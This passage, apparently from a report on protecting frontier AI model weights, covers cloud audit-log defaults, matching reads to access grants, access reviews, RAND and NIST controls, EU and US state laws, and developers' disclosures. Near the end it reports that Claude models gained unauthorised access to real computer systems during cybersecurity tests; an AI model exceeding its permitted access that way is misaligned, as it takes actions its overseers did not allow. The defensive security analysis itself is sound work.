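To find out how a checkpoint leaked, an investigator needs a record of every file read, copy, use of the encryption key, change to the access rules, grant and emergency login. The approval tool records grants, and the login service records logins. The rest has to come from the cloud provider, which by default keeps only part of it:

| Event | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
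|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads or copies a file | Off | Off | Off |
| Somebody decrypts with a key | On | Off | Off |
| Somebody changes the access rules | On | On | On |

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, separates management events, such as changing a bucket's rules, from data events, such as reading a file. AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra for them. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for any bucket with sensitive data, since management events don't include reads of individual files.

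Google Cloud also separates administrative logs from data access logs. It always writes Admin Activity logs and doesn't charge for them, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Data Access logs, which include file reads, cost money. Its *Enable Data Access audit logs* says they are off by default for every service except parts of BigQuery, a database product.

Azure generates records of file reads but doesn't store them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting and chooses where to send them (Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*). Reads, writes and deletions are separate categories, and the customer chooses which to store, so a developer who picks only writes and deletions would have no record of somebody downloading a model.

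These defaults don't log reads, which are the most important events to record for model weights. They suit a company that stores website images, which are read constantly and are rarely secret.

Turning on the data-read log for the main bucket leaves gaps. On AWS, a copy from one bucket to another has a different event name from a download, so an alert that searches only for downloads will miss it. AWS also treats reading a server's disk snapshot as a different type of data event, which the developer has to turn on separately. On Google Cloud, an administrator can exempt particular users from the log. Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity* tells customers to check that nobody is exempt. No cloud log records an administrator reading the weights from a server's memory.

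### The 2023 theft of US government email

A theft from Microsoft's cloud email service shows how much can depend on a log of reads. TechTarget reported that the attackers, a group linked to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The email service accepted the attackers as the mailboxes' real owners without a password.

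The attackers reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China. They had access for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024), whose headline gives the wrong year.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the State Department detected the theft using a log included in its more expensive Microsoft licence. The log recorded each time somebody opened a mailbox item. The department's security staff had written their own alert rule for it, and in June 2023 the rule flagged unusual reads. The department told Microsoft, which then found the other victims. Organisations with the cheaper licence didn't have the log, so they couldn't have run the same rule. Microsoft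 later made the log available to customers on its standard licence.

The log didn't prevent the theft, and it would have been of little use if nobody had written a rule to search it. A developer whose bucket keeps only the default records is in the same position as the organisations with the cheaper licence. Those records cover changes to settings, not downloads, so they will look normal if an attacker uses a valid session to download a model.

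Google Cloud keeps Data Access logs for 30 days by default. If an intrusion lasted six weeks, the logs from its first 12 days would be gone by the time it ended. A year is a more sensible minimum for logs of access to weights, since investigators may not learn of a theft until the stolen model appears somewhere.

### Key caching and lost detail

AWS records each decryption request by default, so a developer who never turned on the data-read log may still have some evidence of reads. On Google Cloud and Azure, the developer has to turn on the key's log separately. Trend Micro lists both Cloud Storage and the key management service among the Google services that need data access logging. Even when it is turned on, the key's log on those two clouds shows the storage service instead of the reader, because the storage service does the decrypting.

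Caching can remove most of the detail from the AWS record. Normally each file has its own data key, so a server that loads a model stored as 10,000 files causes 10,000 requests to the KMS, and AWS charges for each. To save money, a developer can turn on S3 Bucket Keys, which lets S3 get one intermediate key from the KMS and reuse it for a short time to unlock the data keys of many files.

If each load needs only one KMS request, 500 loads a day cause 500 requests instead of 5 million. But each KMS record then names the bucket rather than the file, so an investigator can see that an account used the key at 14:05 but can't tell whether it opened a small settings file or the entire model.

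Caching keys is reasonable if the data-read log is on, because that log still records every file read. A developer who caches keys and leaves the log off has no record of individual file reads. The decryption service described earlier has the same limitation because it returns one key per model. Its records show which server received the key, but not what the server read.

### What the data-read log costs

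The usual objection to logging reads is the volume. With 10,000 file reads per model load and 500 loads a day, the log grows by 5 million events a day.

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, according to the cloud-cost company CloudKeeper, and AWS's European site lists almost the same number in euros. At the dollar price, the 5 million daily events cost $5 a day, or about $1,825 a year. Storage is extra. If each record takes 1.5 kilobytes, a year of logs takes up about 2.7 terabytes before compression, which is not much more than one copy of a trillion-parameter model.

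The bill depends on the number of requests, so a server that fetches one large file in 100 pieces creates 100 events. A developer with 100 times as many requests would pay about $180,000 a year, which is noticeable but small compared with a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars. Google Cloud and Azure also charge for these logs.

AWS lets customers filter data events by account, so a developer could log only reads by people and drop those by inference servers, which make up nearly all the volume. Saving about $5 a day isn't worth it, because the log would then not record an attacker who took over an inference server and downloaded the model again.

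AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events for another $0.03 per 100,000 events analysed, or $1.50 a day here. A dashboard can use them to show trends such as how often accounts read a bucket and how many requests fail, but matching each read to a grant requires the full records.

### Keeping administrators out of the log

An administrator who can read the weights and edit the logs can steal a model and delete the evidence. The logs should therefore go to a separate cloud account or project, run by people who have no access to the weights. Administrators on the weights team may need to search the logs, but they shouldn't be able to change them.

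The log also needs protection from its own administrators. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offer write-once storage, and in its strictest mode nobody can change or delete a file until a set period ends. Nobody can shorten that period either, so if someone mistakenly sets it to ten years instead of one, the developer has to pay for ten years of storage.

AWS CloudTrail offers integrity validation for its log files. Every hour, it writes a signed digest containing a hash of each new log file and a hash of the previous digest. An altered log file no longer matches its recorded hash, and removing a digest breaks the chain of hashes. Validation reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, so it works best alongside write-once storage.

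Advice on AWS logging goes out of date quickly, and older guides may recommend a product that is now closed to new customers. In 2023, AWS described CloudTrail Lake as a service that stored logs immutably for up to ten years. AWS stopped accepting new customers for it on 31 May 2026 and now directs them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service.

Write-once storage protects only the log entries that get recorded, so a careful attacker would turn off the data-read log, or add an exemption, before touching the weights. On all three clouds, the default logs include changes to these settings, so the security team can set an alert on them. The team can also run a small program that reads a harmless file in each weights bucket every hour. If the read doesn't appear in the log soon afterwards, something has gone wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it.

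Logs of individual reads also reveal a lot about how people work. Kern (2026), a dissertation on access management, notes that regulations can restrict access logs because employers could use them for workplace surveillance. A developer can reduce this problem by limiting the log to weights and their keys and letting only a few people search it. The log is also sensitive because it contains the location of every model.

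### Matching reads to grants

If people have no standing access, every read by a person should fall within a grant. A short program can check this:

```
for each read or copy of weights by a person:
    look for a grant with
        the same person,
        a folder that contains the file, and
        start time <= read time <= actual end time
    if no grant fits:
        alert the security team
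```

The program must distinguish people's accounts from workload identities. It's safer to list the approved workload identities and treat every other account as a person's, because an unrecognised account will then cause an alert. On Azure, the log entry for a read through a signed link may not include a user's name. A read without a name can't be matched to a grant, so it should also cause an alert.

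The comparison should use the time the grant actually ended, which may be earlier than planned if the engineer or an approver closed it. The developer shouldn't add an hour of tolerance to reduce alerts, because sessions can outlast their grants and the security team needs to find reads like one at 16:40 on a grant that ended at 16:00. Grant records that arrive late will cause some false alerts, but the program can avoid most of these by checking unmatched reads again after a few minutes.

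Grant records should come from the separate record of approvals, so that an approval forged in the tool doesn't make a read look legitimate. An emergency account has no grant, so any read from it will also trigger an alert.

AWS CloudTrail doesn't send alerts by itself. A developer has to pass its events to another service, such as EventBridge, which can run an alerting program as they arrive. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in general terms, with central logging of security events and automated alerts.

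With five grants a week, there should be almost no unmatched reads, and the security team can afford to phone somebody about each one.

Programs make nearly all of the 5 million daily reads, and they need a different check. An attacker who copies a server's credentials and downloads the model once adds 10,000 reads, or 0.2% of the day's total, so an alarm based on the total would miss the theft. The security team can instead match each download to a server start recorded in the deployment system and check that the request came from that server's network address. A download with no matching start is suspicious even if the account has permission.

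Neither check will catch a thief who reads the approved files during a genuine grant. Against such a thief, the developer has to rely on the approver, limits on outbound data, and the next-day comparison of the request with the engineer's work.

### Who reviews what

The matching program finds people who read weights without permission, but it misses people who have permission they no longer need. Access reviews are meant to find this second group, whose accounts an attacker could use without causing an alert.

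A review that lists only current holders would be nearly empty at a developer that grants access on request. It also has to cover the people who could get access or give it to others:

| Who or what is under review | Who decides | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People with access now | Model owner | Does each grant still match a current task? |
| Eligible people | Model owner, with a security engineer | Have they requested access recently, and do they still work on the model? |
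| Approvers | Security team | Do they still know the model, and does any of them report to a requester? |
| Program accounts | The owner of the program | Does the program still run, and does it read only the models it needs? |
| People who can change the rules | Somebody outside their team | Could they request this power instead of holding it? |
| Emergency accounts | Somebody who isn't a custodian | Are all the custodians still employed, and did the last drill work? |

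Nobody should review their own access. The model owner knows who needs the weights but may be reluctant to annoy colleagues, so a security engineer should help decide who is eligible.

Each review should start from an up-to-date version of the inventory made in the first clean-up, so that the review covers every copy of the weights.

The analyst firm KuppingerCole describes access reviews at regular intervals, such as twice a year, and reviews after events such as a reorganisation, a change of job or a security incident. For weights, these events should also include the end of a project, the release or retirement of a model, any use of an emergency account, and any read that didn't match an access grant.

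The University of Utah requires managers and data stewards to review access to its information systems every four months. It tells managers that their list may include former employees who still have elevated access. Four months is a long time for a former employee to keep access to model weights. The developer should remove people's access on the day they leave and use the regular review to catch any removals it missed.

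Whatever interval a standard requires, reviewing 20 eligible people and a few approvers takes less than an hour. A developer could do this review monthly for its most valuable model and quarterly for the rest.

### Reviewers who keep almost everything

Research on ordinary companies suggests that access reviews may remove few permissions. Groll (2025), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, includes a study of one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, about 84 each, on whether an employee should keep a particular permission. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2%, and made no decision on the other 4.8%.

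A low removal rate could mean that nearly all the permissions were correct. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions is excessive at medium-sized and large organisations, and the average estimate was 22.8%. If that applied to Groll's company, the reviewers found only about one excessive permission in 18. But the estimate is a judgement about organisations in general. A company that reviews access every quarter has probably removed many of its worst errors already, so its true share may have been much lower.

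Groll and his co-authors found more direct evidence of mistakes. They trained a statistical model on each reviewer's decisions, then compared every decision with a vote of the other reviewers' models, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. With a strict threshold, the method flagged 33 approvals as suspicious among 36,181 decisions about one large application. Specialists from the two partner companies checked the 33 and confirmed that 30 were wrong.

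The researchers chose the threshold to produce a short and reliable list, so those 30 don't measure the total number of errors. In one case, a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left the company in the previous month, but a system administrator who hadn't been told they had left approved four other permissions for the same two people. Other errors apparently happened because reviewers pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

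Baumer and colleagues then tested whether the design of the review form could help. They recruited 102 participants from a university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and gave them a one-page description of a fictional marketing department. Each participant reviewed 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The researchers randomly assigned participants, 34 per group, to a form with no preselected answer, "keep" preselected, or "remove" preselected.

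| Preselected answer | Average number removed (80 was correct) | Excessive share of what remained | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 66.1 | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 77.2 | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Participants kept too many permissions even with no preselected answer, although the page contained everything they needed and they had no colleagues to offend. Preselecting "remove" brought the number of removals close to 80, but some of the extra removals were mistakes. The three groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

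Two participants accepted their form's preselected answer for all 160 permissions. The six who finished within six minutes scored 77% on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to permissions people should and shouldn't have. The department's permissions scored 87% before any review, so these six participants made them less accurate on average.

Real reviewers face stronger pressure to leave access in place than the students did, because an engineer who wrongly loses a permission will complain the same day, while one who wrongly keeps it may never be noticed. The student experiment therefore probably understates the problem, though 50% of its permissions were excessive, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see. Several researchers in both studies work for Nexis, which sells access-review software, and the experiment used its product.

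### Removing unused access by default

Kern concludes that access reviews take significant resources but have limited effect. Kern also notes that companies could find unneeded permissions from records of actual use, but often lack those records. A developer that logs every read of its weights has these records and can use them to make many of the decisions without reviewers.

If an eligible person hasn't used a grant in 90 days, the software should end their eligibility automatically. The person can apply again, and the model owner then has to give a reason for adding them. Unused access therefore takes work to keep, whereas usually it takes work to remove. A mistaken removal delays an engineer by perhaps a day, which is less serious than leaving an unnecessary route to the weights.

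The experiment gives this approach some support. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the answers by whether the preselected choice was correct. After correct suggestions, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were excessive, compared with 23.8% after wrong ones. Suggestions based on usage records should be correct more often than preselecting the same answer on every line. But the improvement was modest, and many participants overruled correct suggestions, so automatic removal should work better than a suggestion.

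Emergency accounts and the program that restores backups need an exemption from this rule. The developer should block other unused program accounts for two weeks before deleting them.

Records of use can't identify access that somebody uses without needing it, such as an engineer who opens the raw weights every month out of habit when the ordinary interface would do. A reviewer still has to judge those cases, and the developer can make that easier:

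- The form should say "can download the final weights of Model A" instead of giving the name of a role.
- It should show when the person last read the files, and whether they have changed teams.
- It should group related decisions. One of the suggestions from Baumer and colleagues is to let a reviewer remove all of a leaver's permissions in a single step.
- If a reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline, a person's access should end. At Groll's company, this rule would have settled 3,461 decisions.

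The security team can test reviewers much as it tests approvers, by adding ten plainly wrong entries, such as an invented engineer on a cancelled project, and counting how many each reviewer removes. Companies that pay many people to label data check their work the same way, by mixing in items with known answers.

It's also worth asking reviewers how well they think they did, so the security team can recheck the lists of those who admit to guessing. In the experiment, participants' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly strongly with their accuracy (0.61, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

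### An auditor's test

An auditor can reasonably test for widespread failure of the controls by picking 60 reads at random and asking for the grant behind each one. If 5% of all reads have no grant, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

Reviewing a random sample of log entries is a poor test for theft. In the earlier example, a thief who downloads the whole model once adds 10,000 reads to a day with 5 million. About 0.2% of that day's reads are unauthorised, so a sample of 60 misses all of them 89% of the time. If the sample is drawn from a year of logs, the chance of picking even one is very small.

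Matching the full log against the access grants finds every read without a grant, and a computer can process 5 million records in minutes. The auditor should take the reads from the write-once storage and the grants from the separate record of approvals, then run an independent matching program. The auditor should not use a list that the developer has already filtered, because it could omit reads that had no grant.

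A review of the access log misses any access the log doesn't record, so the auditor should compare the buckets in the log with the inventory, look for hours with no records, and check the list of exempt users. With permission from the security team's manager, the auditor can also read a harmless file in a weights bucket without a grant and time how long it takes for somebody to call.

Sampling is still useful for questions that a program can't answer. The auditor can read 60 requests in full and judge whether each reason was specific, whether the approver was able to question it, and whether the files the engineer opened fit the task.

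## What security benchmarks and laws require

RAND's security levels are the most specific guide to how strict access controls for model weights should be. NIST also publishes a general catalogue of security controls. Both are voluntary for most AI developers. Laws are less detailed. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models, while California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on developers publishing how they manage risks.

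### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should usually stop. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main additions to access control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access log |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keys in a KMS, uneditable logs, removal of unneeded permissions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No persistent access, security review, no direct reading of weights |
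| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | Logs protected by hardware, delays before code changes |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top-priority operations | No second way to recover a key, nobody works alone |

RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a developer's claim to meet level 3 is its own judgement unless an outsider has checked it. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but less on the higher ones.

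At Level 1, RAND recommends giving users only the privileges they need, but the developer can set these by broad role, such as engineering or human resources. A company with 200 engineers could therefore give all of them permanent read access. The developer also has to log which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when. The default settings on Google Cloud and Azure would not meet this requirement because they don't record reads or decryption. On AWS, the default record of decryption might be enough if the weights are encrypted with a KMS key.

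At level 2, the developer must keep all encryption keys in a key management system and control copies of the weights across its network. RAND also introduces the term "sensitive interactions" for direct access to the weights, work on code that can access them, and changes to any code or settings that affect the system's security. An administrator who edits a storage bucket's rules must therefore meet the same requirements as a researcher who opens a checkpoint.

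People must use a hardware security key for each sensitive interaction, or at least when more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last authenticated. The developer must record all these interactions in a log that allows new entries but no edits. The developer must also track what each person, device and service can access, and frequently remove permissions they don't need. This is effectively an access review, although RAND doesn't specify an interval.

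Level 2 still allows the "full relevant development team" access with no time limit. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats at this level but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system that meets only level 2, so a developer worried about its own staff needs level 3.

### What level 3 changes

RAND's level 3 requires that "No one has persistent access." RAND explains this only with brief examples, such as periodic renewal of people's permissions, and sets no maximum period. A permission renewed once a year would fit the wording, yet it would expose the weights as much as standing access does. An auditor should ask how long permissions last before accepting that a developer meets this requirement.

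RAND's summary table lists multi-party authorisation as a protection for sensitive interactions in general, but the full descriptions in Appendix B are narrower. At least two people must approve an update to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. For other sensitive actions, Appendix B requires a review by security staff, which may cause a significant delay. An engineer's request to work with a checkpoint would therefore need a security review, but it isn't clear that it would also need a second approver.

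The strictest requirement concerns what people can do after approval. Even authorised users may not read the weight files directly, because someone who can read them can easily copy them. An engineer with a properly approved two-hour grant to download a checkpoint would break this rule. The developer has to offer at least one of three alternatives:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers call tools that the security team has judged hard to use for extracting the weights.
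- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code on the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave the environment.
- **An isolated network.** Researchers work freely on machines with no outside connections, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices.

RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or under 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, so a single researcher could exceed the total limit by taking out 12 GB in a year. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per weight occupies about 500 GB, so an attacker who controlled fifty such accounts could remove a usable copy in ten months. RAND does recommend assuming four-bit compression and adding a safety margin of at least a factor of ten. A developer should therefore set one limit for everybody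 combined and divide it into personal quotas.

The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. Who is right probably depends on the type of research, because an evaluation score takes only a few bytes but a recording of a model's internal activity can be very large.

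Level 3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. RAND still permits storage on a dedicated cloud network, so the ban presumably doesn't cover the cloud provider. The ban could cover a supplier's approval tool if that tool can give itself permission to read the weights.

### Levels 4 and 5, and the missing emergency accounts

At level 4, hardware must prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. RAND's example is a one-way link that carries records to a separate network and physically can't carry commands back. Cloud companies' write-once storage probably wouldn't qualify, because it relies on the provider's software. The developer must also investigate any communication with the weights' environment that doesn't match a known use.

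Another level 4 measure delays changes to the code through which people and programs use the weights, for at least 24 hours in RAND's example, so that several people can see each change and object. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' devices could get around two-party approval by proposing a change at midnight and approving it a minute later. A developer could reasonably apply the same delay to changes in the approval tool's own rules.

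At level 5, RAND rules out any alternative way to retrieve the keys that protect the weights. If somebody loses the only key, "those data are lost forever". An emergency account that can decrypt the weights would therefore break this requirement. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. It doesn't mention emergency accounts at levels 1 to 4.

The omission causes a practical problem at level 3, where a strict reading of the ban on persistent access would prohibit a permanently active repair account. The ban is probably best read as allowing such an account as an exception, which the developer should document and protect with split custody and alarms.

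### RAND's later work

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. The report describes 44 ways to steal or leak them.

The new levels add to the weight levels. A developer that wants to protect its techniques must first secure the underlying models to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. It can choose different targets for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise dividing information so that few people know all of it. A well-justified request to open a checkpoint may describe an unpublished method, so the developer should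 limit who can read the request history as well as who can read the weights.

RAND's guide to security controls is broader and less demanding. Its list for model weights includes encryption, role-based access, backups and an inventory of production models, but not time limits, emergency accounts, access logs or access reviews. A developer could implement every item on the list and still give a whole department permanent read access to the weights.

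### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) covers every kind of computer system. US federal agencies must use it, but it is optional for most private companies. It overlaps with RAND's security levels, since level 3 includes the measures in a related NIST standard for government contractors.

These controls bear most directly on access to weights:

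- **Account management (AC-2).** The organisation approves new accounts, monitors their use, reviews them regularly, and tells account managers when somebody leaves or changes jobs. Optional additions include disabling inactive accounts and changing privileges automatically as circumstances change.
- **Access enforcement (AC-3).** The system enforces the approved permissions. Optional additions include dual authorisation and an emergency override that leaves a record.
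- **Separation of duties (AC-5).** The organisation divides powerful jobs between people. In particular, those who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit functions.
- **Least privilege (AC-6).** People and programs get only the access their tasks need. Optional additions include regular reviews of privileges and a log of each use of a privileged function.
- **Audit and accountability (AU).** This family covers which events to log, how to review them and how long to keep them. Options for protecting the log include hardware write-once media, storage on a separate system, and dual authorisation.

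NIST SP 800-53 leaves most numbers, such as how often to review privileges, blank for the organisation to fill in. A developer that reviews privileges every month and one that reviews them every two years can both say they have implemented the control. An outsider who hears that a developer "follows SP 800-53" should ask which optional additions it chose and what it wrote in the blanks.

NIST calls approval by two people "dual authorisation" and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily collude. But dual authorisation isn't in any of NIST's three standard baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A developer can therefore meet even the high baseline while letting one person open the weights alone.

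NIST also uses the term "emergency account" more narrowly than most engineers do. It means an account that someone activates quickly during a crisis, perhaps bypassing the normal approval. The system can remove such an account automatically after a set period. NIST calls an account kept available for network outages an "account of last resort", and automatic removal doesn't apply to it. The break-glass accounts described earlier are accounts of last resort. An auditor who confused the two types could make a developer delete the accounts it needs to recover from a lockout.

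NIST recognises that cloud sessions can delay the end of access. When somebody leaves a group, the system may not withdraw their access to a file until they next try to open it. NIST says organisations that need access to end immediately should find another way to cut it off.

The catalogue's latest revision changes little here. NIST released version 5.2.0 in August 2025 to improve the security of software updates (NIST, 2025), and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines stayed the same.

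### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to one kind of system. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the name after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When NIST announced the change on 20 October, the newest document on the project's page was still an outline from January.

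In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The outline covers organisations that use predictive AI, such as a company that screens job applications. A separate volume will cover AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that volume should connect the catalogue to existing guidance on secure software development and on managing the misuse of powerful models. Until it is published, a frontier developer has to do most of the tailoring itself.

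In its outline's section on least privilege, NIST applies the principle to services and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving training pipelines and inference services their own identities, and restricting each service account to specific models and data. This supports giving each job its own workload identity.

Other parts would need to change for frontier developers. NIST assumes the systems are moderate-impact, though it plans to reconsider this. It also suggests that the impact of stolen data may be lower during development and training than after deployment. For a frontier model, theft before deployment may have the greater impact, because an unreleased checkpoint can be the company's most valuable asset and may lack the safeguards that later training adds.

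### The EU's duty to protect models

The EU's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

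The Act's word "adequate" could mean many things, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a more specific way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirement by other means.

Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must decide which attackers they intend to stop, and must include insiders. For unreleased weights, they must keep a register of every place that stores a copy, encrypt the files, and monitor access to the devices that hold them. They may authorise only the people and software that need access, must enforce this restriction with multi-factor authentication, and must audit it at least every six months. They must also limit how many people can access the weights outside a hardened interface.

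The six-month interval is one of the few firm numbers in these documents. Six months is a reasonable maximum gap between formal audits, but far too long if audits are the only check on who can open a new model. The code doesn't limit how long a person's access may last, so a developer could meet the review requirement by keeping the same 20 people permanently authorised and confirming twice a year that they all still need access.

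Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This helps developers with unusual systems, but it also means outsiders can't assume that every signatory uses every listed measure.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

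The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them choose which protections to use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore be in breach if it promises two-party approval for all access to weights but leaves an old script with permanent access. It would be much harder to challenge if it had promised only "appropriate access controls", which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague descriptions even when the engineers have built strong protections. The law also lets developers remove details from the published version to protect their security or trade secrets, as long as they explain why.

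SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents includes the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer might never have to report a theft if the thief copied the model and kept it secret.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline makes good logs more valuable, because without them a developer could easily take three days to work out who read a model's weights.

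Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could help show whether a company does what it says in its published disclosures, which readers normally can't tell. How much they reveal about access to weights will depend on whether auditors examine the actual logs and permissions or only the company's account of them.

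### The five practices compared

In this table, "named" means the document describes the practice, "implied" means a broader requirement suggests it, and "absent" means the developer may leave it out. New York and Illinois have no columns because their laws, like California's, rely on the developer's own framework.

| Practice | RAND's levels | NIST SP 800-53 | EU code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
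| Removing standing access | Named at level 3 | Implied by least privilege | Implied by limits on who has access | Absent |
| Time-limited approval | Implied at level 3 by renewal and security review | Implied by optional controls | Absent | Absent |
| Emergency accounts | Absent at levels 1–4; key recovery banned at level 5 | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Logging access | Named from level 1 | Named | Implied by monitoring | Absent |
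| Reviewing access | Named from level 2, with no interval | Named, with the interval left blank | Named, at least every six months | Absent |

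## What frontier developers have published about these practices

California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also described parts of their security voluntarily. A company can describe a control it already runs, a control it plans and a general intention in much the same words, so readers need to check which one it means.

The table below compares only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety frameworks, and their omission is not evidence of how well they protect weights.

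In the table, "in place" means the company reports following the practice, "promised" means it plans to, and "general words" means it gives too little detail to show what it does. The dates are those of the statements.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Removing standing access | Partly in place (August 2026) | Partly in place (August 2026) |
| Time-limited approval | In place (May 2025) | In place (June 2024); approval but no time limit in the May 2026 framework |
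| Emergency accounts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the May 2026 framework |
| Logging access | General words (May 2025); central logs promised (July 2026) | In place for unreleased weights (May 2026) |
| Reviewing access | Not mentioned | General words (May 2026) |

A practice's absence from a developer's publications is weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it. A developer with two emergency keys in two safes has little reason to publicize them. But both companies say they use a second person's approval to protect weights, and readers can't tell whether either has an emergency account that bypasses this approval.

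### Anthropic's reduction of standing access

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. An October 2024 entry includes a plan to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and to give temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding. It also planned to build research tools that don't need direct access to the weights, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder who opened them.

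In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two-party, time-limited access was working. This control was part of ASL-3, the stronger of the two tiers of safeguards the company then used. Anthropic acknowledged that exceptions and bypasses remained, and said it wanted better metrics to make sure staff resolved exceptions on time. It did not publish the number of exceptions.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives a newer list of controls. The company says that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, and that only devices it manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. It also says it blocks people from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen credential from an outside computer.

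One item in this list requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. This limits how long a stolen session is useful, but not how long an engineer keeps access, because someone with permanent permission could keep logging in. The list doesn't repeat the 2025 statement that permissions expire automatically, although the report still refers to insiders who can request time-limited access. Anthropic redacted part of the item on second-employee approval, and the redacted text may mention automatic expiry.

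Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described a company-wide security effort that began in early April. One result was that fewer accounts, belonging to people or programs, had standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had standing access in April 2026, 11 months after Anthropic reported its two-party system.

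This is consistent with the 2025 account, because inference servers need standing access and some of the accounts may have reached only customer data. But Anthropic gave a single description covering both people and programs, and both weights and customer data, without any numbers. A drop from 500 accounts to either 5 or 450 would fit that description.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work. Most teams had done so by early summer. The company didn't publish the criteria, which might have shown how much standing access it was willing to leave in place.

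Most of this work came before the August post, and before the incidents that prompted it, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents it had reported in July, because they happened in an outside evaluator's environment where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. It says it started the work in April partly because it was using more AI agents, and its existing methods of controlling and monitoring access weren't built for so many.

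### What the Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to

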